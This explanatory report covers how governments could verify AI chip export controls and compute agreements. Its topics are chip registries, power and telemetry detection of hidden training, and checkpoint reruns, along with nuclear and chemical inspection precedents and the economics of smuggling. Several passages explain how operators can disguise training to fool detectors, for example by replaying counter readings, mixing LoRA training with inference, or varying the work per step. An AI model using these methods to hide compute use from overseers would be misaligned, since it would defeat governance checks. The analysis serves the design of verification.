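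China is very unlikely to let American inspectors look for smuggled chips. It has no agreement with the United States allowing this, and its officials may prefer to keep the computing power. US investigators therefore have to study the data centers in western China from outside. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement to stronger sources, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

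Baker and colleagues also suggest that an international agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which nuclear inspectors can sometimes do. Without such an agreement, a refusal is much weaker evidence, because an honest company may also want to keep foreign officials away from its customers' equipment. BIS can still refuse export licenses for the site or blacklist its owner, which could stop future shipments but wouldn't show what is already in the building.

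## Detecting unregistered training

An inspector can count every chip in a data center without knowing whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) therefore argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that registering and locating chips isn't enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

Training is unregistered if someone was required to declare the chips, cluster or customer involved and didn't. Even a fully declared cluster can train a model that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues treat detecting unregistered training as a separate task from finding hidden sites, because a verifier also has to account for how known sites use their chips.

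### How much training a cluster can do

The amount of computation in a training run is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed in the chip maker's specifications. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into useful work. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

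The smallest H100 cluster above the 12-million-TPP rental threshold has 758 chips. Each can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

758 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

This is far below the compute used to train frontier models, but not far from the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that the Beijing company Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2, a strong open model released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Grok 4, released the same month. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

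| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster just above the rental threshold | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 758 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | about 970 |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | about 32,500 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about 162,000 |

### Billing and customer records

A cloud company's invoices show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. In the example, the customer would have paid for 1.64 million chip-hours. Assuming high utilization, that figure gives an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done.

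Finding out what the customer did with the chips is harder. In August 2026, Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to documents filed with regulators in Beijing and summarized in The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, which cites Bloomberg. If each server has the usual eight chips, that is 256 B300s, or 13.8 million TPP. The contracts are good evidence of who rented the hardware and how much, but they don't show whether Moonshot trained new models on it or ran existing ones.

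A customer can also lease GPUs for inference and later decide to train on them. Moonshot discussed leasing at least 8,000 GPUs from a European data center for inference and was also interested in training capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. If those GPUs were B200s and Moonshot used them all for training, they could perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, 24 times as much as the 758 H100s.

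Usage over time can suggest whether chips are being used for training. A training run usually keeps a fixed group of chips busy around the clock for weeks, while a chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users' day. But a company that answers requests from many time zones, or processes documents in bulk at night, can also keep its chips busy all the time.

Unusual payment terms are weaker evidence. Moonshot agreed to pay about half of a $150 million Indonesian rental in advance, when 15 percent is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). A customer with something to hide might offer such terms, but so might one that urgently needs scarce chips. Moonshot reportedly abandoned the deal after the November rule, before the cluster started operating.

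Billing records don't exist when the owner of a cluster trains its own model, and they can mislead if a customer splits a run among several cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the companies can expose such a split only if each can recognize training on its own chips.

### Recognizing training from power and traffic

In each step of training, the chips run the model forward on a batch of data, then work backward to calculate how to change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a large run, the chips then exchange their results, using less power as they do. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference consists only of forward passes, and its timing depends on when requests arrive.

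Three groups published tests of this difference in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used the counters built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and data traffic once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single power meter on a whole facility.

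| Study | Tested on | Result without hiding | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 GPU models, up to 8 chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected in a day |

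Rahman and Tajdari's results are the most useful for cloud companies. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training disguised as cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing or inference. Training on several chips at once was the easiest to recognize, partly because the chips exchange data in regular patterns. Their classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it, even when the disguise was new. When the evader knew exactly how the classifier worked, some tactics evaded it up to 94 percent of the time, until the researchers retrained it.

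Those results depend on accurate counter readings. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter them, but the owner of the hardware can, for example by replaying the readings from a genuine inference job while training something else. An inspector's own probe or meter avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

The hardest case for Gargiulo and Kulp to detect was an operator who trained only a small add-on to a model, a technique called LoRA, and mixed this training with a lot of ordinary inference. They later detected nearly all of this training by looking for a brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters. Their four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent compared with openly training the full model. But they tested a single chip and models with at most 21 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a large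 cluster.

A facility meter would be much easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson and colleagues found that two readings a second are enough, and that only one of eight ways to hide training worked against their method. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step very widely could hide up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. In small-scale tests, though, this made learning less efficient, so the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get an equally good model. That much extra computing would lengthen the 90-day run on 758 H100s to between 174 and 330 days.

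Detection is easier in the simulation than it would often be in practice, because the suspect workload accounts for 90 percent of the facility's peak AI power. If a customer secretly trained on 758 of a data center's 20,000 H100s, the training run's signal would be less than 4 percent of the total, and other customers' jobs could mask it. Inspectors would then need meters on individual racks. Other machines with a regular one-second cycle could also cause false alarms.

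False alarms add up when a check runs all day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of work other than training, mostly in 30-second samples. At that rate, a chip that never trained anything would trigger about 88 alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining a full day of observations, which lets them set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent per run. A regulator watching 1,000 compliant facilities would then expect about one false alarm a day.

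Even a perfect detector of training would miss some violations of the US rule, because it would show that training is happening but not who it is for. It might not distinguish a recommender system, which the rule exempts, from a language model, since both involve training. It also wouldn't help at a smuggler's data center in China, where American inspectors would not get permission to attach a meter.

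Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network instead of classifying the work. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips, but only a slow connection to the outside. A slow connection can easily carry text but not the updates from a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but no access to the customer's code.

### Records that a verifier can rerun

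A developer can also prove what its chips did by keeping records that let someone else repeat the training. It saves the code, the order of the training data and regular snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints at random, reruns the training from the first checkpoint in each and compares the result with the next one.

If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 50, rerunning 60 exposes at least one fake about 95 percent of the time. The reruns take 6 percent of the original computing, or a little over five days on the same 758 H100s. Rounding normally differs slightly between runs, so the verifier has to accept close results without accepting fakes.

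The developer won't want to hand over its model and data, so the rerun has to take place in a data center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" for rival countries. Baker and colleagues also list the unsolved technical problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun.

Genuine records for one training run don't rule out a second run on the same cluster. To detect one, the verifier has to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the records account for 92 percent of them, the other 8 percent is enough for an undeclared training run of 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

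A developer can shrink this unexplained remainder by understating its efficiency. If it ran a job at 40 percent utilization but claims 30 percent, the job appears to have needed a third more chip-hours than it used, and a quarter of the declared time is free for something else. A verifier could catch this by working out how fast the job should run and how much power it should use. Baker and colleagues consider both calculations open research problems.

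### Working backward from a released model

When investigators have no access to the chips, they can estimate training compute from the finished model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. Moonshot reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, which gives

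6 × 32 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 15.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

If a company publishes its model, anyone can count the parameters, but the number of tokens usually comes from the developer and has to be checked against its other statements. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model in 2024, which works out to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed. Together, these figures imply a utilization of about 35 percent, which is plausible. An implied utilization of 90 percent would have suggested that DeepSeek used more chips than it reported, although a developer could avoid such a discrepancy by choosing false figures that are consistent with each other.

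AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* gives Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 2.8 trillion total parameters. If about 3 percent are active, as in K2, and Moonshot used between 15.5 and 30 trillion tokens, the main training run took roughly 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That would occupy between 2,600 and 4,900 H100s for 90 days. The estimate doesn't show where Moonshot trained the model or whose chips it used. DeepSeek, for example, will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

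Performance is an even less reliable guide. More training compute generally makes a model better, so a surprisingly good model could be a sign of undeclared chips. It could also result from better methods or from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A US State Department cable, quoted by AsiaOne, warned that distilled models can seem to match the originals on some tests at a fraction of the cost.

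### The claim about Moonshot and Thailand

On July 22, 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, which the company had unveiled days earlier. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and accessed such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models," as quoted in The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

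Kratsios said that the US government had information about the distillation. News reports of his post don't name a Thai data center, give a number of chips or cite a document that outsiders could check. The word "likely" also leaves open whether Moonshot trained K3 there, trained something else, or only ran models.

Whether Moonshot bought or rented the servers in Thailand matters because selling it the servers would have required a license, while renting it a modest share of a Thai data center was probably still legal in July. AsiaOne says Moonshot acquired servers and used them in Thailand, while The Straits Times treats the acquisition of servers and the use of servers in Thailand as separate claims.

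Moonshot didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, and a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios' comments "entirely unfounded." Moonshot later told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*. Moonshot's explanation addresses the distillation accusation but not the one about chips. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for distillation.

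Customer records provide some evidence of distillation. Anthropic said in February that it had linked more than 3.4 million interactions with its Claude models to Moonshot, through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. This was months before K3 appeared, so it supports a claim about Moonshot's general conduct more than one about Fable. If Moonshot did distill Fable, K3's performance is weaker evidence of a large hidden cluster, because distillation would have reduced the computing power Moonshot needed.

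The rental contracts that Bloomberg found make it more believable that Moonshot seeks restricted chips, but they can't show where it trained K3, because Moonshot signed them in August, after it had released K3, and the Indonesian cluster wasn't due to start until 2027. Invoices or login records from the Thai data center could show where the training happened if they covered the months before July.

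### Training across many small sites

A developer can avoid building a conspicuous cluster by splitting a training run among many sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In decentralized training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

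Ten sites with 757 H100s each would all be just below the rental threshold. Together, they could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days if they lost no efficiency, or 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> if they lost 17 percent. BIS might count them as linked, but each operator may know only about its own contract, and sites this small are hard to find with satellites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

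Public runs of this kind have been much smaller. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using chips on three continents. It reported that the chips spent 83 to 96 percent of the time computing and lost the rest to slow connections. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Covenant-72B, described by its developers in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a fifth of what 758 H100s could do in 90 days.

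Splitting a training run across sites loses time to slow connections, and copies of the model that rarely communicate may also learn less from each step. A secret run split this way would involve more contracts and more people, any of whom could reveal it. Inspectors might still detect it with power meters, since the chips within each site work in sync, but they would need a meter at every site.

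### When training looks like inference

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training.

If a developer generates 20 tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes about 40 operations per parameter and training takes 6, so about 87 percent of the computing is inference. Generation and training can also run on different chips. A data center in Malaysia could generate all the answers, pass every test for hidden training and send the answers to a much smaller cluster in China that updates the model.

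Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may therefore no longer be a reliable basis for regulation. Models also become more capable when they use more computing power for each answer after training, so a rule that covers only training would miss part of what makes them powerful. The November rule partly avoids this problem because its threshold applies to any use of the chips except recommender systems. The drawback is that it also covers Chinese companies that only want to run a finished model.

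## Using registries and searches together

A registry lists the chips that officials know about, while a search can find any chip, listed or not. Officials can compare search results with the registry to see which of the chips found deserve attention and how complete the registry is.

Suppose an investigator buys an H100 from a dealer in Shenzhen and reads its serial number. Nvidia's sales records would identify only the first buyer, but a registry would identify the last confirmed holder. If that holder is a cloud company in Malaysia that reported the chip in its rack last month, the investigator has found a false entry as well as a smuggled chip, and inspectors have good reason to check the company's other chips.

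A registry also shortens the list of suspicious buildings. If analysts find 200 sites in a country that look large enough for 10,000 AI chips, and 185 of them have registered clusters of about the right size, they can concentrate on the other 15. The registered cluster's size has to match as well as its address, because an owner could register a small cluster in a large building and hide another next to it.

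Investigators can use searches to measure how much the registry leaves out. Suppose they read the serial numbers of 400 chips they found without using the registry, and 380 are listed. The registry then covers about 95 percent of such chips, give or take 2 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the investigators were as likely to find an unlisted chip as a listed one. Chips found in a dealer's back room probably include too many smuggled ones to be a fair sample, and chips found on a tour of well-known data centers would include too few.

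### The joint detection probability

Suppose that a registered server has gone to China and a dummy stands in its place. Inspectors checking the registry detect this with probability p, and investigators searching for smuggled servers detect it with probability q. If the two checks are independent, both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

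If p is 60 percent and q is 30 percent, P is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72 percent.

False alarms add up in the same way. In the earlier example of a registry with 10,000 servers, 100 of them diverted, suppose that inspectors wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest servers and investigators 2 percent:

| Officials act when | Diverted servers flagged | Honest servers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
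| Either check raises an alarm | 72 | 683 | 10% |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 18 | 10 | 64% |

Officials could therefore phone the holder after one alarm, and ask a court for a search warrant only after two.

In practice, registries and searches are rarely independent checks, often because both rely on the same seller's records. The registry entry repeats what the seller reported about the buyer, and investigators may use the seller's files to decide which buyers look suspicious. In the Taiwanese case, an Nvidia manager allegedly reported a staged audit as complete. A registry entry based on that report would have been false, and investigators who trusted it would have had less reason to look into the buyer.

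Suppose that the seller's records are false in 30 percent of diversions, and that both checks always fail when they are. To detect 60 and 30 percent of all diversions, the checks have to detect 86 and 43 percent of the other diversions. Together they detect 92 percent of those, or 64 percent of all diversions, compared with 72 percent if their failures were independent. A third check that used the same records could not raise the total above 70 percent, but a tip from a freight worker or a test purchase in China could, because neither depends on those records.

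The formula also assumes that both checks have some chance of success. If a chip never entered the registry, nobody checking the list will notice that it is gone, so p is zero and the total chance of detection falls to 30 percent. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator chooses the route with the lowest risk of detection, which makes the system about as good as its weakest part. In the example, better inspections could raise p from 60 to 90 percent, but a smuggler who can keep chips off the list would still face a risk of only 30 percent. Spending on searches would help more, as would registering chips at the factory, before smugglers can get them.

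Evading one check can also expose a violator to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an owner who builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with such projects, so the owner would probably have to hire one of them, and its employees could report the project.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have long experience with declarations that are correct but incomplete. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For the first 20 years of its comprehensive agreements with these countries, it concentrated on declared material at declared facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Inspectors looked for undeclared production at those facilities, particularly at research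 reactors, but not elsewhere in the country. This limit came more from habit than from law. The agency's board later concluded that the existing agreements already gave the agency the right and the duty to check whether declarations were complete.

Iraq had such an agreement but ran a secret nuclear weapons program, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, after the Gulf War. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of the work took place at facilities the IAEA was inspecting, in buildings next to the ones its inspectors visited. A company could do much the same by registering one hall of H100s and installing more, unregistered, in the hall next door.

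The checks on declared material may still have had some value. Iraq also planned a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA later concluded that this would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation," and that war damage to Iraq's installations prevented it from diverting any of the fuel. However, the agency was judging its own inspections, and Iraq never tested them.

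The inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had information and access that routine inspectors lacked. The IAEA recalls that national sources held what little information existed beyond press speculation, and that the team received edited versions of it. One of the team's first goals was to trace a suspected centrifuge program for enriching uranium. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council had required it to give inspectors unusually broad access. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than by discovering them itself.

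The discovery in Iraq and later events in North Korea led to a reform effort called Programme 93+2. PNNL, a US government laboratory, says the programme was meant to help detect undeclared activities as well as diversion from declared facilities. The IAEA says it could adopt some of the new measures under its existing agreements but needed more legal authority for others, so its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A country that accepts the protocol must give the IAEA more information and wider access for inspectors.

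The protocol is voluntary, though, and enforcing it is up to the participating countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran and the Additional Protocol* (2015). Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that 132 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified an additional protocol by September 2021. Iran began applying its protocol provisionally in January 2016 but later stopped.

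It is easier to check whether an inventory is complete when the government cooperates. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it asked the IAEA to assess the end of the program. The IAEA also had to verify the country's first report of its nuclear material. A chip registry would similarly need to start with a count of the chips already in use.

### Challenge inspections and Syria

Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, must declare their chemical weapons and certain industrial plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects what they declare. The American Chemical Society reports that the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes the routine ones as cooperative visits to verify declarations.

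The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets members act on suspicions of undeclared activity. A member can ask for clarification of another member's conduct. If it submits the request to the OPCW's Executive Council and the doubt remains after 60 days, it can call for a special session of all members. A member can also request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends a team to a suspected site.

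No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organization's staff have no power to start an investigation themselves, as the head of the OPCW reminded members in 2025. During the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for a challenge inspection. A country that requests one might have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. In March 2026, France and other members used a milder option, a joint request for clarification, which is mentioned in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

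A challenge inspection could also face practical problems. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the points of entry that inspectors could use, although the treaty requires them to. Another 20 had given no answer or no usable answer about visas.

Even frequent visits didn't uncover everything in Syria. According to UNIDIR (2026), a UN research institute, the OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that the world's last declared chemical weapons stockpile, which belonged to the United States, had been destroyed. But Syria had left weapons out of its declaration. In 2025 the OPCW said it had no doubt that the former government had continually tried to mislead it about the size of the program. The OPCW calls those attempts unsuccessful, but it is much easier to suspect that a declaration is incomplete than to find what is missing. Syria had declared 26 sites, and more than 100 others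 may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

Inspectors made much faster progress after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. In August 2025, weapons experts who had worked for that government provided information about a location with undeclared items, according to the OPCW (2026). In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors interview witnesses. Similar help from inside a smuggling ring could be more useful than many visits to registered data centers.

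### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are harder to watch than nuclear material in most respects, but they have one great advantage:

| Difference from nuclear material | Effect on a registry | Effect on a search |
|---|---|---|
| Companies make millions of AI chips a year | Many more entries to keep current | Many more innocent chips to rule out |
| A person can carry several in a suitcase | Entries can become false overnight | Smugglers can move the chips before inspectors arrive |
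| Ordinary companies need them | Legitimate holders are everywhere | Owning them isn't suspicious in itself |
| They emit no radiation | None | No detector can find them in a closed box |
| Few firms make the most advanced ones | Registration can begin at the factory | Every smuggled chip has a known maker |

Scher and Thiergart think governments that want to control AI development should treat chips about as seriously as nuclear material. They also admit that lost chips will be hard to find, because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment.

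The last row of the table partly makes up for this. The IAEA has to worry about secret production, as when Iraq tried to produce its own bomb material. Smugglers can't make an H100, so an agency looking for smuggled Nvidia chips has to worry only about secret transfers, starting from a short list of factories. This advantage disappears for chips that Huawei makes in China.

Officials can also tolerate larger losses of chips than of nuclear material. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, but a few missing H100s are not enough to train a powerful model, so a registry can be useful even if it only detects losses of several hundred chips or more. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a slow search for them achieves less than a slow search for stolen uranium, which may still prevent a bomb.

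Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are the closer precedent for commercial clusters because the treaty covers ordinary companies with trade secrets. By 2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. A similar system for large clusters therefore seems workable, although a data center can change its contents much faster than a chemical plant can.

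### Two designs for verification

Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025) examine how rival governments could verify an agreement on AI, and both rely on more than one verification method. Baker and colleagues' study is a RAND working paper that has not gone through formal peer review.

Scher and Thiergart's first step is to locate the chips. Countries would declare their data centers and keep a registry of the chips inside. Inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras could monitor the chips between visits if necessary. Intelligence agencies could meanwhile look for undeclared data centers through human sources, hacking and studies of the power grid, which may be effective for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Once officials know where the chips are, they can check what the chips in each data center are used for.

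Baker and colleagues divide the task by what could go wrong. A country could lie about a declared use of its chips, openly declare a use that breaks the rules, use a declared cluster for something undeclared, or hide a cluster. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four problems by itself:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record traffic between chips
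- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with employees
- national intelligence

For example, the defense against hidden clusters would combine the sensor-based layer with checks on random samples of chips, from manufacture to disposal.

The two studies give some of the same tools different roles:

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
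|---|---|---|
| Registry | Central to the near-term plan | Helpful, but not strictly necessary |
| On-chip checks | A second way to locate chips | One of six layers |
| Inspections | The main way to confirm locations at first | Samples of chips; visits to suspect sites are only a supplement |
| Intelligence | Could help find undeclared data centers | A full layer that may work without the other side's cooperation |

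They agree more closely on what is ready. Scher and Thiergart expect that a registry could be feasible in less than a year and that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments grant access, which they consider the hard part. They estimated that secure on-chip location checks were at least two years away. Two years have now passed, but published tests haven't shown that current chips would withstand attacks by a hostile government. It might be faster to enclose each existing chip with a small secure processor in a tamper-proof case, which they estimate would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

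Baker and colleagues think the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If existing chips turned out to be too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The case for relying on whistleblowers is that large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. With ten people, it is under 10 percent. Violators will choose loyal accomplices and tell them as little as possible, so the real chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues add that AI could reduce the number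 of people needed.

Both studies assume an opponent with the resources of a major country. Scher and Thiergart consider governments that spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. A chip dealer with a warehouse and basic tools has far fewer resources, so a location check that fails the studies' standard could still stop a good deal of smuggling.

### Export controls and treaties

Both designs depend on governments agreeing to let others check on them. China never accepted US export controls, so it has no duty to admit inspectors or declare smuggled chips. Declaring the chips' serial numbers would also help the United States find the suppliers.

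The United States therefore has to rely on methods that don't need China's consent. Baker and colleagues single out intelligence as the one of their six layers that may work without cooperation. But other countries find the results hard to verify, particularly if the intelligence agency won't reveal its sources.

A treaty could require both countries to register their clusters, including those with Chinese chips, and to admit inspectors. The parties would also need to agree on how to handle unclear findings. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to temporary shutdowns of clusters or partial penalties if doubts remain.

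The United States would have to accept the same checks at home and reveal where its largest clusters are, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite that risk.

China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that only helped the United States enforce its export controls. It would be more likely to sign one that set limits both countries want, such as limits on training dangerous models. The negotiators would still have to decide what to do about chips already smuggled into China. If the treaty required China to return them, China would have a reason to leave them out of its declaration. If China could keep them, the registry would be more complete, but the buyers would benefit from having evaded the export controls.

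Baker and colleagues suggest that if officials could verify how exported chips are used, the United States could replace broad bans with narrower limits, and chip companies could sell more. A Chinese buyer might accept inspections in exchange for better chips, if its government allowed them.

The United States could also seek agreements with Malaysia, Singapore and other countries through which chips reach China. These could provide for joint inspections at short notice and a shared register of imports. They would give inspectors a right of access in the countries where many of the known schemes diverted chips from their declared route, but not to data centers in China.

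## Does verification deter diversion?

Checks can find diverted chips without reducing the number that reach China. Suppose a dealer's customers want 100 servers and a new check catches one server in five. The dealer can send 125, lose 25 and still deliver 100. The check makes diversion more expensive, but it reduces the number delivered only if the cost rises enough that some dealers give up or some customers stop buying.

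Inspections, tips and customs searches detected diversion in the cases described in earlier sections. Checks also add to smugglers' expenses, since the staged audit in the Super Micro case allegedly took about 100 people. But even if that audit had cost $1 million, it would have been only 0.04 percent of the $2.5 billion the buyer spent on servers.

### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose that a smuggler sells goods in China at a markup m over the purchase price. If officials catch the smuggler first, the smuggler loses the goods and pays a penalty f. Both m and f are shares of the goods' value. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected profit is

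(1 − p) × m − p × (1 + f),

which is negative when

p > m / (1 + m + f).

If smugglers sell at a 50 percent markup, and those who are caught lose the goods and pay a penalty equal to the goods' value, smuggling becomes unprofitable on average when the chance of being caught exceeds 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 percent.

A 50 percent markup was realistic in July 2025. A rack with eight B200s then cost $420,000 to $490,000 in China, about 50 percent more than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation.

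The newer B300 server has become much more expensive since. Its price in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million ($1 million) by April 2026, while the US price rose only from $500,000 to $550,000 (Reuters, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, in The Standard). In June, the price in China was $1.1 million (Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*). By November, sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). One seller said the price had been $2 million two months earlier, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the same Washington Post investigation.

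| Date | Price in China | Markup | Break-even chance if f = 1 | Break-even chance if f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000–490,000 | 50% | 20% | 14% |
| Late 2025 (B300) | about $570,000 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| April 2026 | $1 million | 82% | 29% | 21% |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 100% | 33% | 25% |
| September 2026 | $2 million | 264% | 57% | 47% |
| November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | about 480% | 71% | 62% |

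The markups from April onward are based on a US price of $550,000. Thubron puts it at about $400,000, which would raise the June markup to 175 percent. The November figures are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less.

The exporter who takes the legal risk doesn't keep the whole markup, because brokers, freight companies and the dealer in Shenzhen also take a share. If the exporter keeps a quarter of the November markup, smuggling stops being profitable at a 38 percent chance of being caught, instead of 71 percent.

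### What penalties smugglers face

Reliable figures for the penalty are much harder to find. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. It estimates that several cases from 2024 could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million. Two of the orders it describes were worth $103 million and $120 million, so a penalty of that size would be roughly twice the value of the goods, or f = 2.

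That is what the authorities could have demanded. No one has been sentenced yet in the Super Micro case, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison in the Gatekeeper case. If smugglers expect to lose only the goods, f is zero and the break-even chance at a 50 percent markup is 33 percent.

Prison is difficult to put into the formula because it has no price and doesn't grow in proportion to the shipment. Suppose a dealer would pay $10 million to avoid it. For a $1 million shipment, f is 10, and a 50 percent markup isn't worth a risk above 4 percent. For a $50 million shipment, f is only 0.2, and the same dealer would accept a risk of up to 29 percent. The threat of prison may therefore deter small dealers more than large ones.

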